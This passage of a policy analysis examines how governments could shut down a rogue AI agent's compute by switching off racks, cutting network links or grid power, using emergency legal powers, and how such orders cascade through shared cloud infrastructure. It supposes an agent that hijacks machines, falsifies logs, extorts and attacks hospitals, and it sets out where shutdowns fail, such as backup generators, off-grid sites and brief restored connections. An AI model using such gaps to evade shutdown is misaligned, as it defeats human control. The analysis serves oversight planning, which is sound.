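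| Network connections | Every cable and wireless link in use | Carriers and data-centre operator | Hours | Every service on those links, though the computers keep running |
| Grid supply | The building and the lines that feed it | Utility | Minutes to disconnect, possibly days before backup fuel runs out | Every tenant without backup, and perhaps the neighbours |

### Finding the machines

Investigators would probably start with internet addresses in the victims' logs. They can usually trace an address to the company that registered it, which is often a cloud or hosting firm. That firm's records can show which customer and server were using the address. If the agent is relaying its traffic through hijacked computers, investigators have to repeat the search for each one, and some may be abroad.

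The owner of a data centre can seldom identify the machines to shut down without help. A colocation operator knows which tenant rents each cage and how much power the cage draws, but the tenant may rent its machines to other firms. Officials might therefore need records from the operator, the tenant and the tenant's customer to identify the right rack.

Governments often lack a basic register of who is computing where. McEntush (2026), in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*, reports that by June only 28 of 377 companies had answered a Texas survey on their resource use. Officials in one county had to consider a tax waiver for a "Project Patriot" without knowing which company was behind it. McEntush defends code names while a company looks for a site, because a famous buyer can raise land prices. The European Union requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use every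 year, but the reports do not cover which models run there.

Electricity records are little help in finding a small target. If the agent needs 16 servers with eight AI chips each, at roughly 10 kilowatts per server, it draws about 160 kilowatts, which is less than 1 per cent of the load in a 20-megawatt building. The utility would have no reason to notice it, and an order to close the building to stop the agent would also stop more than a hundred times as much unrelated computing.

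### Switching off racks or a building

Once officials have identified the racks, switching them off is easy. Many racks have power strips that staff can control remotely, and a technician can open the circuit breakers or pull the cables. Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, which cuts power to all the equipment in the room, including battery power. Many large data centres avoid installing one because operators fear that someone will press it by accident.

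If the operator refuses, or wants legal protection before it acts, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court. A US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, which is long enough to shut down a machine before both sides argue the case. Officials would still have to present evidence to a judge, and the agent's falsified logs would make that evidence harder to gather.

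The 2011 shutdown of Rustock, a network of about a million hijacked computers that sent spam, is a good precedent. Microsoft sued the unknown people behind it in February. In mid-March, with a court order and the help of US marshals, the company seized the network's command servers from five hosting providers in seven American cities. The spam stopped almost at once. A court can therefore authorise a coordinated shutdown at several sites, but this one took about a month to prepare, and the servers did not adapt during that time.

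A raid can also disrupt other customers of the same data centre. In June 2011, FBI agents interested in one customer of the hosting company DigitalOne removed three racks of equipment from a data centre in Virginia, and dozens of other customers lost the servers that ran their websites. Closing a whole building is more disruptive, because colocation centres commonly house equipment for banks, hospitals and telephone networks as well as AI firms.

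In October 2023, a contractor's mistake cut off part of the cooling at an Equinix data centre in Singapore. DBS and Citibank lost services there, and their backup arrangements did not work properly. About 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions failed over the following hours. An order to close the building would probably have affected the banks similarly and given them even less chance to prepare.

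Some AI campuses have only one tenant, so officials could close them with much less damage to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Equinix's Cy McGeady, Who Called Power AI's Binding Constraint, Joins Ratepayer Fights* (2026) raises the question of whether shared sites serving banks and networks could accept interruptible electricity as a training campus might. A training run can usually resume from a saved copy of its progress, whereas a failed card payment disrupts a customer's purchase immediately. But even a single-tenant campus may serve a model that hospitals use.

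### Disconnecting the network

Disconnecting machines from the network is less destructive than cutting their power. The agent can no longer send instructions to its victims or receive replies, but the machines keep running, so investigators can examine what is in their memory. In a colocation centre, staff can often unplug one tenant's links without touching anyone else's.

Cutting the network connection does not stop the computing, however. A training run inside one building could continue, and so could anything the agent had already planted on its victims' machines. If the operator normally stops servers remotely through the control plane, officials who cut the network before shutting down the servers may lose that option and have to send someone to the racks.

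Colgan and colleagues warn that officials would have to deal with many private companies, because a data centre may have links to several carriers and internet exchanges, and missing one link could defeat the order. In November 2008 two carriers voluntarily disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled much of the world's spam, after a journalist sent them evidence. This was far quicker than a court case, and worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight. But a few days later McColo got back online for about 12 hours through a third carrier, and its customers used the time to move data to servers in Russia. An AI agent could use 12 hours of restored access at least as well.

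A US president might use section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 to compel carriers to disconnect a site. In a proclaimed national emergency, the section lets the president close radio stations or put them under government control. Congress added an equivalent power over wire communications in 1942, but it requires a proclamation that there is a war or a threat of war involving the United States. The president can then close any "facility or station for wire communication", have its equipment removed, or let a government department take it over with compensation to the owners.

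The power over wire communication requires a war or threat of war, which makes it hard to use against a rogue agent. A cyberattack by a foreign government might count as a threat of war, but an extortion scheme run by a commercial firm's malfunctioning software almost certainly would not. The power over radio can be used in more situations, but data centres mainly use fibre-optic cables. The wording about wire communication fits a carrier's cables and switching equipment fairly well but is a poor fit for a hall of AI servers. An order would therefore probably close the links and leave the computers on.

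The penalties are also small for a modern company. A firm that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $5,000, and an individual up to $1,000 with up to a year in prison, unless they intend to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. A company subject to the AI Kill Switch Act could be fined $20 million a day. A carrier would probably obey a president anyway, but its lawyers would have good grounds to question the order's validity. Colgan and colleagues describe legal powers to compel disconnection in general as ill-suited, untested or both.

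Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, considers disconnection on a much larger scale as a response to an AI that has already spread around the world. He concludes that it would severely disrupt essential services and probably still not work fully, because the internet has many alternative routes. An order against one known building avoids most of that damage, but it works only if the AI is nowhere else.

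### Federal powers over electricity

Opening a breaker at a substation takes seconds. A large data centre campus often has its own substation, so a utility could cut it off without blacking out the surrounding town. But American utilities generally have a duty to serve their customers and can disconnect them only for reasons such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, usually after giving notice. Compute Law Blog explains that states have traditionally regulated retail electricity service and the connection of large customers, so a federal official cannot simply order a local utility to drop a customer.

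The main federal emergency power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It lets the Secretary of Energy, after finding that an emergency exists, order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. These remedies are all ways of supplying electricity, and they do not include cutting off a customer. A lawyer could try to argue that a rogue AI counts as an emergency, because the statute lists shortages of power, fuel and equipment as examples and then adds "other causes".

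The Trump administration has used the section aggressively, mostly to keep power plants open. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, begins with a May 2025 order that halted the retirement of the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists a similar order requiring a unit at Craig, Colorado, to stay available from 27 September to 25 December. The essay criticises the shift of control over the grid from expert agencies to the president. An administration willing to read the law this broadly might also try to use it to disconnect a data centre, though a judge could fairly object that the wording fits keeping a plant running much better than disconnecting a customer.

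In 2026 the department also began using section 202(c) for data centres' backup generators. On 26 January it authorised PJM, which runs the largest US grid, to direct backup generators at data centres and other large customers to operate. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026) cites a sudden rise in demand and a shortage of electricity and generating plant as the justification. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) lists the order's expiry date as 31 January. Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, received a similar authorisation on 26 January.

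The department issued further orders for PJM in May and at the end of June, and one in late July for a grid covering 17 states. PJM could use the generators only as a last resort before or during an Energy Emergency Alert 3. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) explains that at that stage a grid operator may have to cut off ordinary customers. Moving a data centre to its own generators leaves more electricity for everybody else.

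PJM could also curtail grid power to data centres under the May order, but only to those with backup generation, according to *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads during hot weather* (2026). The computers at those sites would therefore keep running on backup power. To stop an AI system, an official would need an order that also cut off the generators.

These orders still show how quickly the government can act. PJM applied for the May order on 17 May and received it the next day. The June order took three days from application to signature. PJM could call on transmission owners and local distribution companies to carry out the orders, so a chain of command exists. Some sites have followed such instructions. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that backup generation ran in February, when the department issued three orders to prevent blackouts in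 Florida. But everyone involved in these cases wanted to keep the power on, and the data centres lost only fuel. A utility might hesitate much longer over an order to shut down a paying customer's business.

Section 215A of the same act is closer to what officials might need against a rogue AI. If the president declares a *grid security emergency*, such as an imminent cyberattack on the grid, the secretary can, without notice or a hearing, order measures to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. The order can last 15 days, and the secretary can renew it. If the hypothetical agent were about to disable the power companies it had broken into, the secretary could order those companies to defend themselves. It is less clear that the secretary could order a utility to disconnect the agent's data centre, and the section would not apply if the agent had attacked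 only hospitals.

### Texas and the curtailment of large customers

Texas comes closest to having an off switch for data centres. Its Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, applies to sites that use more than 75 megawatts. According to Compute Law Blog, these sites must cut their power use during grid emergencies and are not paid for doing so. Large sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their demand remotely, which some press reports called a kill switch.

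The Texas law is meant to prevent blackouts like those of February 2021, when a winter storm left millions of people in the state without power. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, can act when electricity is short, and its instruction can allow a site to use backup generation instead of reducing its computing. The law does not provide for curtailing a customer's electricity because its software is dangerous. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals while electricity was plentiful, the law's condition for curtailment would not be met.

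The conditions for individual sites are stricter but have the same limitation. McEntush cites a 760-megawatt campus that CyrusOne is building beside a gas plant in Freestone County. Regulators approved it on condition that it could cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT. Two data centres run by Crusoe in Armstrong County received the same condition, and the second must also be able to shed its entire load. To a grid operator, shedding load means drawing less electricity from the grid, so a site with enough backup power could presumably comply without stopping any computers.

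Texas already has remotely controlled equipment at large sites and staff experienced in using it, both of which an AI shutdown would need. The legislature could fairly easily allow the equipment to be used in AI emergencies as well. It would have to require sites to turn off their backup generators, and decide who is competent to declare an AI emergency, because a grid operator has no expertise in judging whether an AI system is out of control.

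### Backup power

A data centre is built to keep running when it loses its grid connection. Batteries take over within milliseconds and usually last several minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start and reach full power. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after their grid connection was cut.

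In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds. About 60 data centres automatically switched to backup power, and the grid lost roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. The computers kept working, but grid operators had to deal with a sudden surplus of electricity. Many of the sites stayed on backup power until staff reconnected them by hand. A government that disconnected several big campuses at the same time could cause the same surplus, so a utility would want to stagger the disconnections.

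A data centre cut off from the grid can run only until its generators use up their fuel. Many data centres store enough diesel for one or two days. A 20-megawatt building running for 48 hours needs 960 megawatt-hours of electricity, which takes about 260,000 litres of diesel, or roughly nine tanker loads. Officials could stop new deliveries, but the agent would still have two days to copy itself or finish its work. They could also send people into the building to turn off the generators, but those people could switch off the racks directly.

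In July, the US Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026) put the unused backup generation available nationwide at more than 35 gigawatts. Grid operators can use this as a reserve in a heatwave, but much of it is an obstacle to an official trying to stop a computer by cutting its grid supply. Some training sites probably have less backup than ordinary data centres, since an interrupted run can resume later.

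Other sites will have no grid connection. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt off-grid data centre in West Texas with its own gas-fired generation. Microsoft and Chevron are developing one of about two gigawatts 30 miles away. No utility could disconnect either site. To cut the power, officials would have to order the power plant's operator, which might also own the data centre, or the gas pipeline company to stop supplying it.

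Developers build this way mainly because of the wait for a grid connection. According to Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn* (2026), a 100-megawatt connection in northern Virginia takes about seven years, while a developer using converted jet engines can have a data centre running within 24 months. xAI has installed eight such engines in Mississippi, with a combined capacity of up to 400 megawatts, to supply its Colossus 2 site in neighbouring Memphis, Tennessee. A Tennessee official would need Mississippi's help to turn them off. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that if data centres kept expanding at the current rate without using more of the grid, up to 58 per cent of their power demand would have to be met from other sources. If anything like that happens, legal authority to disconnect customers from the grid will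 cover a shrinking share of AI compute.

### How other countries differ

A power shutdown should be faster where there are few sites, the state owns the grid, and AI machines are housed in separate buildings. It should be slower where data centres generate their own electricity or share buildings with essential services.

| Country | Number and size of sites | Control of the grid | Main obstacle |
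|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Thousands of data centres | Mostly private utilities under state regulators | Divided authority and growing on-site generation |
| Ireland | More than 80 data centres, using 22% of metered electricity in 2024 | State-owned grid operator and a mostly state-owned network company | Backup power, and generation that new sites must provide |
| Singapore | More than 70 data centres with over 1.4 gigawatts of capacity | Owned by a state investment company | Many shared buildings, with banks among the tenants |
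| China | A large number of sites, spread over many provinces | Two state-owned companies supply nearly all of the mainland | Finding a particular workload |

China has already cut off electricity to stop a particular kind of computing. On Friday 18 June 2021, authorities in Sichuan province ordered the closure of 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines by that Sunday, a very short deadline by American standards, and told state electricity companies to stop supplying any mines they found. The mines were easier targets than an AI agent would be because they were whole sites devoted to one activity, many had come for Sichuan's cheap hydroelectricity, and officials did not have to separate a dangerous program from harmless ones in the same building.

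Ireland has few data centre sites and a largely state-owned grid, so its government would have far fewer companies to contact than Washington would. However, the energy regulator's December 2025 policy requires new data centres to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the demand they request. This is sensible in a country where data centres use more than a fifth of the electricity, but it will allow more of them to keep running after being cut off from the grid.

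In Singapore, officials could probably reach every significant operator within hours. It would be harder to decide whether to deliberately cause another failure like that of October 2023, which disrupted banking services. State ownership of the wires would make an order quicker to carry out, but it would not protect banks that use the same data centre.

### The case for energy levers, and the reply

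Supporters of using electricity to control AI argue that a large AI site is hard to hide because it needs land, transformers, cooling and often hundreds of megawatts. The developer cannot move the substation that supplies it, even though they can copy a model in hours. Power controls also fail for different reasons than software controls do. If an agent has taken over the control plane, it might block every remote command to stop its servers, but an electrician can still cut the power by opening a manual breaker.

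They also point out that a large customer needs permission to connect to the grid, so a regulator can require it to disclose its tenants and backup generators before any emergency. Some electricity companies already distinguish between kinds of computing. Hydro-Québec, for example, has a separate rate category for cryptocurrency mining above 50 kilowatts. In June, US federal regulators asked grid operators for new kinds of service for large customers willing to limit their electricity use, according to Broadband Breakfast. Customers that accept interruptions would at least have practice at cutting their use.

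Critics reply that these measures are too blunt. In the earlier example of a 160-kilowatt agent in a 20-megawatt building, more than 99 per cent of the computing lost would be unrelated to the emergency. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security calls a universal switch nearly impossible and advises businesses to concentrate on controlling their own agents and blocking those of others. Conditions on new connections would also be uneven. The think tank IFP (2026) describes the American rules for connecting large customers as a patchwork of inconsistent utility practices.

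The critics are right about a small agent in a shared building, where switching off a few racks is quicker and less harmful than shutting down the whole building. Their objection is weaker for a large training run. Such a run may fill a whole campus for weeks, so officials would have time to find it, few unrelated customers would be affected, and the developer could not quickly move it elsewhere. Even for a large run, the order would have to cover the batteries, generators and any private power plant as well as the grid connection. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

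## How a restriction spreads through shared infrastructure

An order to stop one set of machines can also stop machines in countries whose governments gave no order. A hospital's AI service might run in a nearby data centre but depend on a foreign cloud company to manage the machines and a server abroad to check users' passwords. If the order stops the company or the server, the hospital loses its service even though the data centre itself is untouched.

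Researchers model such arrangements as *networks*. A network's *nodes* can be data centres, companies or software services, and its *links* are the connections between them. A *hub* is a node with far more links than most. A *dependence link* joins a node to something it needs in order to work, as a server needs electricity. A *cascade* happens when one failure causes others along these links, and those cause more.

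### An example with three countries

Suppose three countries host 100 units of AI compute between them. Country A hosts 60 units, all run by its own firms. Country B hosts 30, of which A's firms run 24 and local firms run 6. Country C hosts the other 10, all run by local firms, but 4 of these depend on an identity service in A that confirms who each user is before the machines accept instructions.

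| Order | Stopped in A | Stopped in B | Stopped in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's order binds only A's territory | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| A's order binds A's firms everywhere | 60 | 24 | 0 | 84 |
| The same order, once C's dependent units fail | 60 | 24 | 4 | 88 |
| B's order binds only B's territory | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The first two rows count only the machines the order stops directly. In the third row, B loses 80 per cent of its compute and C loses 40 per cent. A has twice as many machines on its soil as B, but its order can stop almost three times as many.

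A's government has a legal claim to the 24 units in B because its own firms run them, and it could probably get a list of them. It has no claim to the 4 units in C, and officials in both countries might learn about the identity service only when those machines stop working. The 4 units add to the order's reach if A is trying to stop all AI computing, but if the target is one dangerous model that nobody is running in C, their loss is collateral damage.

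The units in C may also fail later than the others. Identity services commonly issue credentials that are valid for a fixed time, so a machine that has just renewed its credentials might keep working for hours. The total would then be 84 units at first and 88 by the next day.

The United States is the real country most like A, because it can probably claim jurisdiction over 70 to 90 per cent of the world's compute, based on territory or nationality.

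### Random losses and the removal of hubs

Network theory gives a precise form to the idea that a few nodes can matter much more than the rest. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had its links placed at random, so most nodes had a similar number. The other grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. Under this rule, a node with 50 links is 25 times as likely to gain the next one as a node with two. This produces a few hubs with many links, while the large majority of nodes have only a few.

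The researchers then removed nodes and measured the average length of the shortest path between those that remained. In the network with hubs, removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random did not lengthen the average path, but removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. This network broke into small fragments after the researchers had removed about 18 per cent of its nodes, starting with those that had the most links. The network without hubs broke up at about 28 per cent, and it made little difference which nodes they removed.

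They found the same pattern in a map of the real Internet, which then consisted of 6,209 separately run networks. Removing 2.5 per cent of the networks at random did not change the average path length between networks, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it. The Internet began to break apart when about the best-connected 3 per cent, fewer than 200 networks, had been removed.

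A network with hubs survives random losses because they nearly always hit small nodes. Equipment failures are fairly random, so a cloud company can have them every day without its customers noticing. But a government chooses which companies receive its order, and would naturally start with the largest. In the three-country example, an order that stopped C's local firms would remove 10 units, while one that stopped A's firms would remove 84.

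The percentages from this research measure whether nodes can still communicate, so they are of little use for judging the reach of a shutdown order. A data centre that loses its best route to the rest of the world can continue a training run. The Internet map also left out physical locations, which matter to a government because its authority depends on where things are. After the attacks of September 2001, Gorman, Schintler and colleagues tried to add locations for American data networks in *The Revenge of Distance*. They noted that the two coasts had better connections to each other than to the interior, and cited research in which the loss of a hub city could cut off smaller cities that relied on it. They had no complete map, because the private companies that owned the network mostly kept the locations of their equipment secret. A government planning an AI shutdown would have the same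 problem mapping dependence links.

### Cascades between networks

Failures can spread much further when two networks depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of power stations and computers. The computers need electricity, and the power stations need the computers to control them.

In the model, every power station depends on exactly one computer, and vice versa. The cascade starts when some power stations fail at random. This cuts other stations off from the power network's main cluster, and those fail too. Each failed station disables the computer that depends on it. Losing these computers splits the computer network, which disables more computers and then the power stations that depend on them. The process repeats until nothing more fails.

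For networks with randomly placed links, the researchers calculated exactly how much damage they can withstand. If each node has *k* links on average, a single network keeps a large working cluster as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial failure. Two interdependent networks need more than about 2.46/*k* to survive. With four links per node, a single network can lose almost 75 per cent of its nodes before the cluster disappears, but the interdependent pair can lose only about 39 per cent.

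The pair also collapses with much less warning. Just before the threshold, about 31 per cent of its nodes still work after the cascade. Just past the threshold, almost none do. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, contrasts this abrupt collapse with the continuous decline of an isolated network.

Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs make the interdependent networks in this model more vulnerable to random failures, although they make a single network less vulnerable. This happens because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, which a random failure can easily cut off. For a fixed average number of links, a network with more hubs must also have more of these poorly connected nodes.

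The model leaves out backups, so failures are more severe in it than in most real infrastructure. A data centre with backup power, for example, will seldom suffer the immediate loss assumed in the model. Software dependencies are often less well protected. A huge cloud region may rely on one small service to look up addresses or check passwords, and a spare copy is no help if it has the same fault. Officials cannot use the theory to predict how many services an AI shutdown would disable, but it is a reason not to assume that a small order will have small effects.

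### Hubs as chokepoints

Businesses build hubs for efficiency, and governments can then use them for coercion. Farrell and Newman (2019) describe two ways of doing this in *Weaponized Interdependence*. A state with authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it (the *panopticon effect*), and it can limit or penalise others' use of the hub (the *chokepoint effect*). A shutdown order to a large cloud company would be an example of the chokepoint effect.

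The main example is SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. SWIFT began operating in the 1970s to replace slow and insecure telegrams. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank could hardly do international business without it. In March 2012, SWIFT disconnected a number of Iranian banks after the European Union legally required it to.

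According to Farrell and Newman, a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. The United States had both in finance, but it needed its allies to agree because SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium. On the internet, it could make American companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut off other countries. If several states share the hubs, they may have to act together, though not always. In 2018, SWIFT again suspended some Iranian banks under American pressure, even though the EU opposed the new American sanctions.

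AI compute meets the first condition better than the second. The United States has authority over most of the large cloud companies, but its legal institutions for shutting down AI compute are less developed, and the AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill. Anthropic still obeyed the Commerce Department's order in June 2026, although the order's legal basis was doubtful, so a government may be able to use a chokepoint without strong legal institutions.

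Farrell and Newman argue that important global networks have become more centralised, because users gain from joining the hub that everybody else has joined and cannot easily leave it on their own. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected global networks to develop many hubs and become less lopsided over time. The ownership of AI chips so far supports Farrell and Newman, since five American companies hold a rising share.

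An AI developer can leave a cloud provider more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT. A bank gains nothing from a rival messaging system until other banks join, whereas a developer can rent chips from another provider without persuading anyone else to move. The main obstacles for the developer are the cost of moving and the shortage of spare chips. A government's leverage through cloud providers may therefore be very strong in the first days of an emergency and weaker a few years later, once the emergency has given other countries a reason to build alternatives.

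### The AWS failure of October 2025

An accident in northern Virginia shows how a fault can spread through a cloud's control plane. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that updates internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Late on 19 October 2025, one copy of this software was running slowly and applied an old list of addresses. A second copy then deleted the list because it was out of date. DynamoDB was still working, but systems trying to connect to it could no longer look up its address.

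Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14 hours, largely because of the service that rents out machines. Its management software holds a temporary lease on every physical server and must use DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. The leases gradually expired during the failure. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and then a backlog of network settings delayed new machines further.

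Most of the trouble was in the Virginia region, but some spread to other countries. Some customers got errors when signing in to the management console in other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used a common type of AWS credential could not run queries in Redshift, a data-analysis service, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia. Customers who used accounts stored in Redshift itself were unaffected. These Redshift customers were in the same position as the 4 units in country C. The failure also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*.

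In *Sovereign 2.0*, Stark and Wilkie (2026) argue that countries should pay more attention to this kind of dependence. A government can require a cloud provider to keep machines and data inside its borders, but the provider may still handle identity checks, encryption keys or technical support from abroad. They propose that no single provider, jurisdiction or support chain should be able to determine what happens in a crisis. Both authors work for the consulting firm Accenture as well as a university, and they offer a framework rather than measurements. But the Redshift fault illustrates their concern, because a customer who checked only where its data was stored would not have seen the link to Virginia.

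The AWS failure has a serious limitation as a model for an AI shutdown, because it stopped customers from starting new machines but left existing ones running. A rogue agent on a rented server would probably have kept working. The failure might even have protected it. According to AWS, the management software could not change the state of machines on a server without a lease until that server got a new lease, so staff trying to stop the agent remotely could have had to wait.

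A government that wants to use a cloud's control plane needs it working. An order that disabled the control plane first could leave the target running and block thousands of harmless customers from starting anything new.

### The drone strikes in the Gulf

The Iranian attacks on AWS sites in March 2026 had more local effects. AWS divides each cloud region into *availability zones*, separate data centres or groups of them that can take over from one another. On 1 March, objects hit a zone in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS's notice that the fire department had shut off power to the facility and its generators. AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

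The fire department had in effect carried out a complete territorial shutdown. It could cut the grid supply and the backup generators together because its people were at the site, and it did not need legal authority over Amazon's headquarters.

A day later, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company expected a prolonged recovery.

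The Emirates lost two of their three zones at once. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that customers' recovery plans failed because they assumed that only one zone would go down. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank reported significant outages, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan. Careem, which many residents use for taxis and food deliveries, also went down. All the companies Christian names have their headquarters in the Emirates, although he describes the disruption as global. The strikes seem to have mainly affected customers who had put their systems in the damaged region, with much less disruption reaching other countries through the control plane.

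Local law made the losses worse for some of those customers. Banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep their data inside the country, so they could not legally restart their services in Europe or Asia. Such rules are meant to protect a country from foreign control, but in a territorial shutdown they would also stop local users from avoiding the order by moving their services abroad. That would help if the target were one of those users, but it would harm the other local users.

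Customers in Bahrain had more time. AWS began advising them to move after the first zone was damaged in March. Most had moved by the time disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A month's warning before an AI shutdown would spare many uninvolved customers, but the developer of a dangerous system could also use that time to move elsewhere.

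In September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). An orderly shutdown should not cause such a loss, because switching off a machine leaves its storage intact. But the attacks may make future shutdowns harder. The Times of Israel reports that the Emirates are considering dispersing a planned AI data-centre project and putting parts of it underground, which would give officials more sites to visit if they later wanted to close it.

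### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A restriction can also spread because a company does business in the country that imposes it. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in western India. On 18 July 2025 the European Union added Nayara to its sanctions list. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's access to services including Outlook email and Teams, which its staff used for meetings and messages.

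India had not adopted the European sanctions. Nayara took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court and argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services on about 30 July, before the court ruled on the dispute. By then Nayara had started using an Indian email provider.

Microsoft most likely wanted to avoid any risk of breaking European law, though it did not publicly set out its full legal reasoning. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the Union and apply to business done there, and Microsoft has large European subsidiaries. Nationality jurisdiction in the strict sense does not explain this case, because Microsoft itself is an American company. In the three-country example, B's order might likewise stop more than 30 units if A's firms feared losing their business in B.

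Restrictions like this can be reversed quickly, which matters as much as how they spread. In the models of cascades, a failed node stays failed, but Microsoft could restore Nayara's accounts as soon as it chose to. A customer's lawsuit, a host government's complaint or a new legal opinion can therefore lead a company to lift a restriction within days. Nayara was one customer that had lost office software, and restoring its email endangered nobody. But a company would probably be much slower to restart an AI system that a government had called dangerous, and in June Anthropic waited for official permission.

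### Iran's national gateway

Iran's internet shutdowns of 2026 are the best-measured example of a government using a single hub to cut off a whole country. Most of the country's international traffic passes through the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, and a research institute has a second, smaller connection. Local internet providers depend on these gateways, so the government can cut them all off without sending an order to each one.

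*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) combines data from several monitoring groups into a timeline. Ordinary traffic began to fall sharply at 8 pm local time on 8 January and had almost stopped a little over two hours later. Only about 3 per cent of the usual targets still responded to test signals from outside Iran. Some of those responses may have been errors, and the rest probably came from government bodies and other users whom the authorities allowed to stay connected.

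The government imposed a second shutdown from 1 March to 26 May. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) used daily internet scans to count the Iranian computers visible from abroad. The number fell from about 935,000 in early January to 2 per cent of that level in the first shutdown, and to about 1 per cent at the lowest point of the second.

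In January, Iran's state telephone company lost 98.7 per cent of its visible computers, commercial providers lost 95.5 per cent and mobile networks lost 94.4 per cent. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka take the similar size and timing of these losses as evidence that the government acted at the central gateway, since separate companies would be unlikely to match each other so closely. Some networks listed as Iranian stayed online, including part of the hosting company ArvanCloud. Their traffic reached the internet through foreign carriers without crossing the gateway.

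A country with many independent links would be much harder to disconnect. Egypt was an intermediate case. In January 2011, its government got the main internet providers to disconnect within a short time, but one of them, Noor, stayed online for several more days. In the United States or Germany, a very large number of networks arrange their own international connections. If each carrier independently had a 95 per cent chance of carrying out an order on time, the chance that all of them would do so is about 90 per cent with two carriers but only about 13 per cent with 40. One open connection can be enough to provide access, as the brief return of the spam host McColo showed.

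The Iranian measurements also show that officials who rely on one type of outside measurement could be wrong about both a shutdown and the recovery from it. During both shutdowns, the gateway discarded traffic, but Iran's networks continued to announce most of their addresses to the rest of the world. Monitoring that tracked only these announcements showed little change. After each shutdown ended, scans showed more than three times as many Iranian computers as before. Most of the extra computers did not exist, because a device at the gateway was replying on behalf of unused addresses.

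The gateway example applies best to AI shutdowns in a country that gets its AI services from abroad. Closing the country's only gateway would cut off nearly all of its users from those services within hours, while the models kept running for everybody else. It would have much less effect on AI compute inside the country. Iran has built a domestic network so that local services can work without the outside world, and a data centre on such a network could keep training a model or answering local requests. However, the Iranian authorities also cut much of that network in the initial phase of the January shutdown.

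The world's AI compute has no equivalent gateway. The large cloud companies come closest, but there are several of them, and each can stop only the machines it manages. An order to one of them would be more like disconnecting one of Egypt's larger providers than closing Iran's gateway.

### Spare capacity and missing measurements

The cascade models also assume that no other node takes over a failed node's work, but AI services often have substitutes. Notion moved its customers' agents to another Anthropic model within hours of the June order, and AWS's customers in Bahrain moved to other regions.

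How much work can move elsewhere depends on how large a hub the order removes. Suppose every unit in the three-country example is normally 70 per cent busy. If B closes its 30 units, 21 units' worth of work has to move, and the remaining 70 units have exactly enough spare capacity to take it. If A's order stops 88 units, about 62 units' worth of work has to move, and the remaining 12 have room for less than 4. Removing a hub therefore limits displacement, while closing a smaller country's data centres does not. But an emergency may involve only one agent on a few servers, and the remaining 12 units would have ample capacity to run it.

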